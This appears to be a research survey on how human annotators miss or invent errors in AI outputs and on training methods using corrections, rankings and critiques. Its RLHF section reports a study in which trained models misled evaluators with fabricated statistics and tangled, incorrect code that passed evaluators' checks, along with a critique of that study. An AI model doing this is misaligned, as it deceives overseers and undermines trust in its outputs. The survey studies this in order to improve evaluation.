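To measure how many errors annotators miss, researchers need a fuller list than the annotators produced. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) compiled one for 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers judged each answer as a whole and then section by section. GPT-5 also looked for errors in the sections. Where two annotators disagreed, or an annotator disagreed with GPT-5, medical experts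 and fact-checkers separately decided whether the section contained an error.

Individual annotators found only 21% of the sections that medical experts judged to contain errors, and 20% of those that fact-checkers judged to contain them. When annotators reported an error, the medical experts agreed 87% of the time and the fact-checkers 75%. Annotators therefore missed errors more often than they reported false ones. All of a section's annotators agreed that it contained an error in just six of 1,741 sections.

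Part of this gap arises because the adjudicators sometimes counted missing information and bad citations as errors, which the first annotators had not been told to do. The disputed sections were also not a random sample. But many of the missed errors were serious. The medical experts reported a major error in 35% of their initial judgments, which they made before reading anyone's comments.

Annotators also miss errors in summaries, which should be easier to check because the annotator has the source text and needs no outside knowledge. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) rechecked 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled as consistent with their sources. They used a language model to find possible errors, then decided which were real. They found errors in 128 of the summaries, could not decide about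 88, and kept 284 as consistent. Across the full dataset, which also included summaries with known errors, the second pass raised the number of errors from 1,627 to 2,131. The first list was therefore at most about 76% complete, even though the researchers had already revised it once by hand.

People miss things in other labelling work too. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled more than 10,000 texts with attributes of the speaker. For eight of the nine attributes, over 90% of the labels they assigned were right, but they often found only about half of the texts that should have had a label. One text they missed was an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

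Incomplete labels also distort tests of error detectors. If Cecil and Freedman had used only the sections on which the first annotators agreed, 2% of GPT-5's reported errors would have counted as real, compared with 90% under the adjudicated labels. This comparison favours GPT-5, because its reports partly determined which sections the adjudicators saw. Still, a developer who trusted the original labels would have rejected a useful detector because it found errors that people had missed.

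### Errors in confident prose

Annotators are more likely to miss an error when the response sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They instructed the models to write some responses assertively and others hesitantly, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who evaluated the responses. The crowdworkers marked which of seven types of error each response contained, and were asked to consult Wikipedia or Google when checking for factual errors. The researchers checked a sample of 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

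| Style of response | Factual errors reported by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Assertive responses contained the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. For hesitant responses, crowdworkers reported 57% as many errors as the researchers found. The figure was 21% for ordinary responses and 9% for assertive ones. These ratios are only rough estimates of the share of errors that crowdworkers caught, because the researchers checked a smaller set of responses and some of the crowdworkers' reports may have been wrong. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

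Overall scores reflect factual errors even less. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to mark errors in 900 responses and another group to score the same responses from 1 to 5. A refusal to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's request had much less effect. In the later experiment, scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. Better responses may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that annotators reward tone for its own sake. But a policy trained on such scores could raise its reward by sounding more certain, without making fewer errors.

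### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes its wrong answers harder to recognise. The study used two tasks, with 250 sampled questions for each. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, were given the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct decisions.

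Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, and no person rated responses during training. For the reading task, one reward model imitated human judgments of similar arguments, and another imitated the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this rule because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

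Correctness barely changed after training, but evaluators approved more of the outputs. Among questions that the models answered wrongly both before and after training, approval rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reading reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the increase, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

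The outputs showed what misled evaluators. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. In one case it made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so students relied more on their own tests. Some incorrect programs passed all of those tests.

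Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original paper's code and dispute that its training was ordinary RLHF. The training program cut each story to 482 tokens, which by GPT-4o's assessment left too little information to answer the question in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. For programming, the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

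Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the Chatbot Arena reward rose while accuracy did not. They then switched to Llama 3.1, gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but again shortened the stories for the policy and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. They report that Wen's team considers the limited information a deliberate part of the design, because human judges also work with limited information.

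The criticism seriously weakens the claim that standard RLHF produces this effect, and the size of the increases probably doesn't carry over to models trained with adequate information. But it doesn't invalidate the human measurements. Even before reinforcement learning, evaluators approved 41–47% of the wrong reading answers, when guessing would give about 50%. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong. Together, the two studies suggest that the danger is greatest when the person or system supplying the reward cannot check the answer.

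### How the task changes what annotators find

Three minutes is too short to read a 5,000-token passage, or nearly 4,000 words. The reference answers for the reading task came from three to five people who worked without a time limit. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for checking a pair of responses and report median earnings above £13 an hour, which implies that the typical worker took less than three minutes to check both for every type of error. Neither study varied the time, so neither shows how many more errors people would have caught with twice as long. Wen's programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, but not enough to offset the harder task.

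Annotators need sources for many judgments, but they may not use the ones they have. Cecil and Freedman required the students and AI researchers to identify at least one source, and each group still found few of the errors. The summary annotators had the source text. Annotators can look up a claim that seems doubtful, but they have no reason to look up a false claim that sounds ordinary. The adjudicators had an easier task because someone had already pointed to a section and described the suspected error.

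The size of the unit under review also affects how many errors evaluators miss. Cecil and Freedman found that ratings of a whole answer correlated only weakly to moderately (−0.39) with the share of its sections that contained errors. Among answers with three or more sections and the highest possible accuracy rating, most had an error in at least one section. Annotators who review smaller units have more occasions to stop and check, although the low completeness figures above come from section-by-section review.

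Checking a response against a list of error types can also influence an evaluator's overall judgment. Hosking and colleagues found that the overall scores of workers who had just checked for specific errors followed those errors more closely than the scores of workers who had not. A developer who wants factual accuracy to affect preferences can therefore ask evaluators about facts before asking which response is better, though this deliberately changes what the preference measures.

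If annotators are asked to report only errors, the safest response is one that says very little. *Multimodal RewardBench* gives "This is a photo of a person" as an example of a caption that is too generic to be adequate, though it contains no mistake. *Multimodal RewardBench* asked annotators to report major omissions, such as gaps in a mathematical argument, as well as errors. This changes which response wins, because annotators can reject a vague description even if nothing in it is false.

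The same instructions limited annotators to major problems. In pilot rounds, some annotators had objected to details they could not check from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Under the final version, annotators were to look for clear visual errors, flaws in reasoning and errors of knowledge, and to explain each major problem briefly. The share of comparisons on which annotators did not disagree about the better response rose from 63% to 75%, in addition to the increase in unanimous decisions about correctness described earlier.

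Annotators may agree more often partly because they no longer report small or disputed errors, so higher agreement doesn't mean that they found more errors. This is a sensible tradeoff for a test set, since a disputed label makes every score less reliable. In training data, however, the small errors that annotators ignore remain in the preferred responses. The developers changed several instructions at once and did not count missed errors, so the effect of each change on the number of missed errors is unknown.

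### Missed errors and false alarms

Annotators who are asked to report anything suspicious will flag more true statements as errors. Suppose a response makes 50 statements, three of them false. An annotator who catches 80% of the false statements and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones will report 2.4 real errors and 2.35 false alarms on average. Searching harder might raise these rates to 95% and 10%, which would increase the real errors reported to only 2.85 but double the false alarms to 4.7. As models improve and make fewer errors, false alarms become a larger share of the reports. If only one of the 50 statements were false, an annotator at the original rates would report about three false alarms for every real error.

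False alarms harm training. An annotator under pressure to find mistakes might object to the correct word "oranges" because the fruit could be tangerines. If the annotator changes it to "fruit", the model learns to replace accurate descriptions with vague ones.

Human evaluators sometimes report errors that aren't there. Hosking and colleagues showed workers some responses written for a different prompt. The mismatch should lower a response's relevance score, but it doesn't make the facts wrong. Workers still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these responses, apparently because a poor overall impression affected their individual judgments. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers rechecked 108 passages that crowdworkers had marked and judged only 45.3% of the marks correct, although the workers had passed a qualification test. Some of the other marks may have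 been real errors assigned to the wrong category.

Low overlap between annotators can come from missed errors or from false alarms. Suppose two annotators work independently, each finds a share r of the errors, a share q of each one's marks are right, and their false marks never coincide. Then we would expect a share q × r of one annotator's marks to appear among the other's. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same texts, and their overlap, measured as an average of the two annotators' matching rates, was 0.28–0.34 even when any shared words counted as a match. We would expect an overlap of 0.3 if every mark were right and each person found 30% of the errors, or if half the marks were right and each person found 60%. Someone has to check the marks to distinguish the two cases.

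Majority voting is a poor way to combine such reports. If three annotators each have a 20% chance of catching an error, close to what Cecil and Freedman measured, the chance that at least two catch it is 10%, and the chance that at least one does is 49%. Voting helps only when each annotator is more likely than not to catch the error. If each annotator also flags 0.3% of true statements, accepting every report on the 50-statement response yields about 1.5 real errors and 0.4 false alarms, while majority voting yields 0.3 real errors and almost no false alarms.

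Collecting every reported error and having someone else check the reports is therefore more effective. In the example, the checker examines about two statements instead of 50. More than half of the errors still go unreported, so developers may add errors suggested by a model. The checker also has to decide cases where the evidence is inconclusive. Peisakhovsky and colleagues removed 181 of their 1,586 examples because they couldn't decide whether the suggested errors were real.

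Adjudicators also disagree with each other. In Cecil and Freedman's study, two medical experts reviewing the same section agreed on whether it contained an error 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Some experts who at first saw no error changed their minds after reading the comments. Comments can help adjudicators notice real errors, but a persuasive comment that is wrong can also lead them to record an error where there is none.

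## Corrections and marked errors in vision models

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early test of training on corrections. The researchers gave about 1,400 prompts, a mix of questions and requests for descriptions, to a vision-language model called Muffin and asked annotators to rewrite the false segments of its responses. The edited responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

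Yu and colleagues divide the difference between two separately written responses into three parts: the quality people care about, superficial features that happen to accompany it, and random variation in wording. The random variation increases the number of pairs needed. When annotators correct a response by replacing its errors, almost all of the difference between the original and the correction is in the quality people care about. If they mostly delete errors instead, the corrected responses are consistently shorter, and the model can learn to leave things out.

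### A score that favours corrected words

Under DPO, the words before the first edit cancel, but the words after it don't. The phrase "beside the scales" may appear in both versions, but it follows "cat" in one and "coat" in the other, so the model gives it different probabilities. Those differences affect the update even though the annotator left the words alone. Yu and colleagues therefore replaced the log-probability of a response with a weighted average over its tokens:

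$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i \in u} \log p_i + \gamma \sum_{i \in c} \log p_i\right], \qquad N = |u| + \gamma|c|$$

Here u is the set of unchanged tokens, c is the set of corrected ones, and p_i is the probability of token i given the image, the prompt and the preceding tokens. With γ set to 5, each corrected token counts five times as much as an unchanged one. If four tokens in a 20-token response are corrected, those four carry 20% of the weight when all tokens count equally and 56% under this score.

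Dividing by N stops longer responses from getting larger scores. It also turns DPO's sum into an average, so a given β restrains training less. The two losses therefore differ in this averaging as well as in how they treat corrected words.

### What the corrections improved

Yu and colleagues report that their method reduced Muffin's hallucination rate by 34.8%, but this figure covers only errors about objects. The share of responses with any error fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a reduction of 26%. Human annotators checked 146 responses for this test, 50 of them long descriptions and 96 answers to questions. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of responses.

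| Training | Any error | Object errors | Position errors | Number errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, before further training | 109 | 49 | 24 | 38 |
| Fine-tuning on visual questions only | 95 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Visual questions, then corrections with ordinary DPO | 84 | 32 | 17 | 17 |
| Visual questions, then corrections with the weighted score | 81 | 32 | 11 | 21 |

Before using the corrections, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, an existing set of human-answered questions about images. That step alone accounts for 14 of the 28 responses in the overall improvement. It reduced number errors but not object errors. The corrections then removed 18 of the 50 object errors.

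Ordinary DPO on the same corrections did almost as well as the weighted score. They differed by three responses out of 146, and the standard error of each share is about four percentage points. The weighted score was better on positions and worse on numbers. The corrections therefore mattered far more than the weighted score.

The gain is larger on an automatic test, where the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. The test compares the objects in each description with those that people have labelled in the image. It counts only common objects from a fixed list, so a model can improve on it while still getting colours, positions and unusual objects wrong.

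Fine-tuning on visual questions can also reduce errors by making answers shorter. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained the model LLaVA with and without 83,000 yes-or-no questions from the same dataset. Adding the questions raised its score from 1.3 to 2.0 on MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test marked from 0 to 6. But its score on a general test of conversation and description fell from 81.0 to 30.4, probably because it had learned to answer in a few words. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive responses can do well on MMHal-Bench.

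Brevity doesn't seem to explain all of Muffin's improvement, since its informativeness score rose from 33.4 to 40.0. But its scores fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed description and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning, so Yu and colleagues' claim that the model became more trustworthy without becoming less helpful is only partly right.

The corrections did seem to weaken one common cause of hallucination, models' association of certain objects with certain scenes. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated typical living-room objects in 41.8% of living-room descriptions, compared with 25.2% of descriptions overall. Across four kinds of scene, the average increase in the hallucination rate when the scene matched the objects was 9.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5, 5.0 for GPT-4V and 1.7 for the corrected Muffin.

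### Corrections compared with rankings

Sun and colleagues had collected the main alternative dataset of human feedback, for a model they called LLaVA-RLHF. Annotators saw two responses to the same prompt and chose the one with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if the responses tied. The 10,000 choices cost about $3,000. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices, then used it to train the policy with PPO.

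The reward model often failed to distinguish true responses from false ones. Ordinary RLHF raised the 7-billion-parameter model's general score from 86.3 to 93.4 but left its hallucination score at 1.8, because the policy had learned to write longer responses instead of more accurate ones. Sun and colleagues then gave the reward model extra facts about each image, such as five captions written by people. They also penalised length and wrong answers to questions with a known answer. The hallucination score rose to 2.1 and the general score to 94.1, with no more human choices. The rankings contained useful information about hallucination that the original reward model could not use.

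Yu and colleagues compared the two forms of feedback by training Muffin on 2,200 of Sun's choices that concerned hallucination. About 200 corrected responses reduced the hallucination rate as much as the 2,200 choices. At 2.65 corrected segments per response, 200 responses contain about 530 individual corrections, so the advantage is smaller by that count. A correction also takes longer than a choice, so the cost may not fall by the same factor of eleven as the number of items.

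The experiment changed both the form of the feedback and the source of the responses, so it also can't show how much each contributed. Yu's annotators corrected Muffin's own responses, while Sun's annotators ranked responses from LLaVA-SFT+, the model that Sun and colleagues were training. When Muffin was trained on Sun's data, it was therefore learning from another model's mistakes, some of which it might never make.

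Yu and colleagues also used the corrections of Muffin's responses to train LLaVA, whose hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. The same corrections reduced Muffin's rate by 15% after the fine-tuning on visual questions. The two models differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence that corrections are less effective when they are used to train a different model. A fair comparison of ranking and correction would have some annotators rank Muffin's responses and others correct the same ones.

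### Corrections that the model would rarely write

Once annotators correct a model's response, the result is no longer something the model wrote. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO therefore can't make good use of it. They start from the KL penalty, which is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the policy's responses. If the reference probability of a response approaches zero while the trained policy gives it a fixed positive probability, the penalty goes to infinity. They conclude that the policy can never learn a strictly off-policy response.

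The limit is correct, but it doesn't apply to an edited response, because the output layer of a language model gives every token a probability above zero. The penalty also grows only with the logarithm of 1/π_ref. If the reference model gives a response a probability of 10⁻³⁰, raising that to 1% adds about 0.6 to the KL divergence, before multiplication by β.

A low probability for a whole response doesn't make it off-policy either. If a model gives each of 85 tokens a probability of 70%, the response has a probability of about 7 in 100 trillion, even though it is typical of the model's writing. It is more useful to compare the probabilities of the original and the correction at the point where they diverge.

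Suppose that after "Beside the scales there is", the model gives "a black cat" a probability of 30% and "a folded coat" 0.1%. The best policy under the penalised objective is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), so the coat becomes as likely as the cat if its reward is higher by β × log 300, which is 0.57 when β is 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means annotators prefer the coat only 64% of the time. If the coat's probability were one in a million, the required difference would be 1.26, or a preference of 78%. The KL penalty therefore allows the model to learn small edits, even surprising ones.

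DPO gives each pair a weight that starts at one half and shrinks as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows. Yang and colleagues also argue that an early update can make the chosen response many times more probable, and so prevent further learning, while the response is still too rare for the model to produce. The effect depends on the length of the edit. If β is 0.1 and the probability of "a folded coat" rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.33. When an annotator rewrites most of a response, the changes in many words add up and the weight can fall much further.

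DPO can also lower its loss without teaching the model the correction, because the loss compares the change in the correct word's probability with the change in the wrong word's. Suppose training reduces the probability of "cat" from 30% to 0.03% and leaves "coat" at 0.1%. The loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.41. The model has almost stopped mentioning a cat, but it is no more likely to mention a coat, and might omit the object or call it a dog.

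Yang's measurements fit this explanation. For 200 responses that had needed substantial revision, DPO hardly changed the probability of the revised versions. Yet the same training greatly reduced hallucinations. The model had most likely learned to avoid the deleted statements without learning to make the new ones. Its descriptions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were actually in the image.

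### Fine-tuning on corrections first

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to fine-tune the model on the corrected responses before preference training, so that the corrections become something it would plausibly write. Their method, OPA-DPO, has four steps:

1. The model to be trained responds to 4,800 prompts about images.
2. GPT-4V compares each response with the image and a reference answer, rates the errors sentence by sentence, and revises the false sentences as little as possible.
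3. The model is fine-tuned on the revised responses and the reference answers.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer both of these to its original response, with the fine-tuned model as the new reference.

The loss in the last step has two additional terms. One trains the model to assign a correct response a higher probability with the real image than with 30% of the pixels masked. The other penalizes it for making the preferred responses less probable.

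Yang and colleagues tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER, a set of 1,004 images with detailed object labels. The hallucination rate is the percentage of descriptions that mention something not in the image, and coverage is the percentage of labelled objects that the descriptions mention.

| Training | 7B: hallucination rate | 7B: coverage | 13B: hallucination rate | 13B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
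| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 31.8 | 51.9 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 21.4 | 54.1 |
| Preference training only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 11.6 | 47.9 | 12.8 | 48.3 |

Preference training without the earlier fine-tuning still removed about a third of the 7B model's hallucinations, so the strong claim that DPO cannot learn from off-policy corrections is wrong. For that model, the two steps reduced the hallucination rate by 11.5 and 12.1 points separately and by 23.1 points together, almost exactly the sum, as one would expect if each step taught something different. For the 13B model, the combined reduction of 19.0 points was larger than the 14.7-point sum of the separate reductions, so the fine-tuning probably made the later preference training more effective.

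Fine-tuning slightly increased coverage, while preference training lowered it. This suggests that fine-tuning taught the model the content of the corrections, so it could replace an invented object with a real one, while preference training mainly taught it to avoid errors, so it said less. The 7B model also gave fewer "yes" answers when Yang and colleagues asked it yes-or-no questions about objects. The precision of those answers rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, but the drop in their number lowered overall accuracy from 84.9% to 82.6%.

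With the full method, doubling the samples from 2,400 to 4,800 reduced the 7B model's hallucination rate from 15.1% to 11.6%. Fine-tuning alone gained little from additional samples, so a larger dataset seems to help mainly in the preference step.

These results come from AI feedback, since GPT-4V wrote the corrections. Human annotators might phrase their edits less like the model, which would make the extra fine-tuning more useful, or they might find errors that GPT-4V missed. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of making corrections on-policy, because the fine-tuning step gives the model extra training on good responses. Adding the same amount of fine-tuning on other accurate descriptions would help separate the effect of on-policy corrections from that of extra training.

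Fine-tuning on better text can make a model's responses less accurate. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their corrected version of Muffin on 1,200 long descriptions that GPT-4V wrote from scratch. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of responses with any error rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above Muffin's original rate. GPT-4V could detect details that Muffin couldn't, so Muffin learned to guess such details. Minimal corrections avoid much of this problem because they keep to the objects and level of detail in the model's own responses.

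### Giving serious errors more weight

Several methods change the loss to focus training on the errors, but the gains are small compared with those from the corrections. In Yang's experiment, removing the weights for erroneous sentences and misread images raised the 7B model's hallucination rate from 11.6% to 12.6%. Removing the comparison with masked images raised it to 15.4% and caused about 16% of descriptions to end in repetition.

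*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) weights errors by severity. GPT-4 and GPT-4V first labelled sentences with the type of error, a reason and a severity from 1 for a minor detail to 3 for a major invention. Xiao and colleagues then trained an open model to produce the same labels, and a second model used its labels to rewrite false responses. Their loss multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by that response's average severity per sentence.

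Under this weighting, if one sentence out of five contains a major error, the average severity is 3/5, or 0.6, so the rejected response counts for less than under ordinary DPO. The shared words at the start of the two responses also no longer cancel. They count fully in the corrected response but only 60% in the original, so training raises their probability. If this opening contains an error that the detector missed, such as the wrong colour for the apron, the model becomes more likely to repeat it. An average severity above 1 makes the shared opening less probable, even if it is correct.

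Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, reused 8,386 of the published pairs to compare severity weighting with ordinary DPO. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and, on two tests, counted the descriptions that included invented objects.

| Training | Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 35.9% |
| Ordinary DPO | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| Severity-weighted DPO | 38.0% | 25.1% |
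| AI-screened pairs, severity margin | 36.0% | 25.5% |
| AI-screened pairs, severity margin, examples in the judges' prompt | 40.3% | 26.9% |

The severity margin requires a larger gap between the two responses when the rejected one contains worse errors. For the last two rows, two AI judges also screened the pairs, and a pair passed if either approved it. The judges rejected 568 pairs when given only instructions and 1,254 when the prompt included two examples. Another model tried to repair the rejected pairs, and the repairs that passed a second check went back into the dataset.

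The longer prompt more than doubled the number of rejected pairs, but the resulting model was slightly worse. Alqahtani and colleagues did not repeat the training runs or have people check the judges' decisions, so the differences between the trained models are too small to rank them. All four versions clearly reduced hallucinations, and ordinary DPO worked about as well as the more complicated losses. Coverage on AMBER fell by one to two points in every case.

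### Rankings with scores and reasons

The largest of these human-labelled datasets, *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), keeps rankings but adds explanations. More than 50 annotators worked for two months on responses to about 30,000 prompts covering images, videos and safety. Strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the responses. Annotators scored each response for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, gave their reasons, and ranked the responses to each prompt.

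To keep the rankings informative, annotators also wrote a correct answer when all the responses were equally poor, and inserted errors to create a worse response when all were equally good. The rankings produced more than 120,000 preference pairs, many of which overlap, as InstructGPT's did.

Zhang and colleagues trained on every pair of responses with different ranks, using a version of DPO that adjusts β for each pair:

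$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\left[1 + w\left(1 - e^{-k\delta}\right)\right]$$

Here δ is the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses, and w and k are settings. A pair with equal scores gets the starting value β₀, and the value approaches a maximum of (1 + w)β₀ as the difference grows. This gives close pairs less influence, since their labels are more likely to be wrong.

The table gives results for three small models before and after training. Higher is better in the first two rows and lower is better in the others.

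| Measure | InternVL2-1B | LLaVA-OV-0.5B | LLaVA-OV-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation score (LLaVA-Wild) | 73.8 → 75.8 | 74.6 → 79.2 | 90.7 → 97.9 |
| Win rate in conversations (WildVision) | 41.8% → 49.0% | 12.6% → 14.6% | 15.2% → 37.2% |
| Average rate of unsafe behaviour | 46.6% → 38.9% | 65.4% → 47.1% | 40.2% → 13.9% |
| Hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench | 55.2% → 55.4% | 49.0% → 46.3% | 38.5% → 38.5% |
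| Descriptions with an invented object | 38.7% → 37.0% | 42.7% → 42.3% | 44.0% → 41.7% |

The 7B model became much safer and better at conversation, but its hallucination rates barely changed. Yang and colleagues reduced hallucination far more with 4,800 corrections. The two projects had different starting models and aims, so their sample sizes aren't directly comparable. Still, a ranking that combines helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics gives the model only indirect evidence about which words were false. Corrections address that problem, but corrected image descriptions probably wouldn't teach a model how to respond to dangerous requests.

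MM-RLHF's results are also evidence against a strict version of the off-policy objection, because the small models learned a lot from responses that other models had written. However, Zhang and colleagues added a fine-tuning loss on the preferred responses for some models. Like Yang's remedy, this loss directly raises the probability of text that the model would otherwise rarely write.

Training on on-policy responses can be limited by the quality of what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues had LLaVA-OV-7B write eight responses per prompt, ranked them with reward models, and trained on the resulting pairs. This worked much less well than training on human-ranked responses from stronger models, though the comparison can't separate the effect of who wrote the responses from the effect of who ranked them. On some hard multiple-choice questions, all eight responses were wrong, so no ranking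 could have identified the right answer. In such cases, a developer may need a correction or a response from outside the model.

### How the written reasons helped

Zhang and colleagues used the annotators' reasons to train the reward model to write a critique of each response and then score the response based on that critique. They tested it on 170 pairs and also counted the prompts for which it ordered every pair correctly.

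| Use of critiques | Pairs ordered correctly | Prompts with every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50% |
| Trained on the annotators' reasons | 79% | 57% |
| Trained on the reasons after GPT-4o had expanded them | 85% | 67% |
| Given the annotators' reasons during the test | 93% | 87% |

The annotators' reasons were accurate but terse. They helped a little as written, although Zhang and colleagues don't consider the improvement significant, and they helped more after GPT-4o turned them into fuller critiques. GPT-4o was told to add detail without introducing new claims, so the judgments still came from people. For the market stall, it might expand "coat, not cat" into an explanation that the description mistakes a folded coat beside the scales for an animal.

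The test is small. Adding the annotators' reasons produced about seven more correct pairs, and expanding those reasons produced about ten more. The benefit also depended on the type of question. For long responses, accuracy rose from 70% without reasons to 92% with the original reasons and 100% with the expanded ones. For short answers, it fell from 79% to 68% and then partly recovered to 71%. An annotator could prefer a long response for many reasons, so stating the reason removes more uncertainty than it does for an answer of a few words.

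The figures in the last row suggest that the reward model can score responses accurately when given a good critique, and that its main weakness is writing the critique. They are not a realistic estimate of accuracy, though, because the annotators' reasons often reveal which response they preferred.

### Marked faults in generated images

Annotators can rewrite a false sentence, but few can repaint part of a picture, so feedback for image generators tends to mark errors without correcting them. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang et al., 2023) introduced RichHF-18K, a dataset of such feedback on about 18,000 generated images.

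Annotators marked the places where an image looked implausible, such as a hand with six fingers, and the places where it didn't match the prompt. They also selected the words in the prompt that the image had omitted or misrepresented, and scored the image for plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. If the prompt asked for a black cat asleep beside a set of scales and the generator drew a folded coat instead of the cat, an annotator would mark the coat and select "cat" in the prompt. A low overall score alone wouldn't distinguish this mistake from a distorted hand.

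Liang and colleagues trained a model to predict these marks and scores for new images, then used its predictions to improve Muse, an image generator. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Muse on its own images with high predicted scores, and people preferred the fine-tuned version's images more often than the original's. In another, they used the predicted fault regions as a mask so that Muse redrew only those areas. The annotated images came mainly from versions of Stable Diffusion, so the predictions helped a generator that had not produced the training data.

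The fine-tuning used the predicted scores, while the marked regions guided repairs to finished images. The improvement from fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that marked regions train a generator better than scores do. The clearest advantage of marked regions is in repair, because a score doesn't identify which part of the picture to redraw.

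## Written critiques, edits and step-by-step labels in language models

Suppose an email announces that a meeting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday, and a model summarises it as "The meeting is now on Friday." An annotator can replace "Friday" with "Thursday", write that the day is wrong, or mark the faulty word. Each kind of feedback needs a different training method.

### Critiques followed by edits

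In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) had one group of annotators criticise responses and another group edit them. More than 7,000 people in over 80 countries took part. For each response, three to five annotators each wrote a critique of 50 to 250 words, starting with a verdict that ranged from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Science and coding questions went to people with a relevant degree or work experience.

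The editors saw only the critiques of the three annotators whose verdicts agreed most. When one annotator disagreed with four others, the researchers usually found that the lone annotator was wrong. Showing editors only these critiques could discard useful ones when errors are hard to see. In Cecil and Freedman's study, for example, a reported error was usually real even though most annotators had missed it.

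The researchers excluded responses from editing if most annotators found them perfect, because there was nothing to improve, or if most found them unhelpful, because they needed a complete rewrite. The final dataset has critiques of 81,642 responses but edits of only 14,461.

In the early rounds, many editors ignored the critiques and changed whatever they disliked. These edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it. Edits that followed the critiques lengthened the same responses by 33 characters.

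Wang and colleagues used the data to train two versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one to write critiques and one to revise responses based on them. At first, the revision model returned about 30% of responses unchanged. Most words in an edited response also appear in the original, so a model trained to predict the edited text word by word can get most of it right by copying. The researchers then trained a reward model to prefer good edits to unchanged text and to edits that ignored the critiques. Reinforcement learning with this reward model stopped the copying, so the system needed preference pairs as well as edits.

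The table shows the results when the two trained models, or simpler substitutes, revised the answers of Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B. Both tests use a model as the judge. AlpacaEval has mostly simple questions and Arena Hard has difficult ones.

| Revision | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Nemotron's own critiques and edits | 64.6 | 84.6 |
| Trained editor, no critiques | 67.4 | 84.5 |
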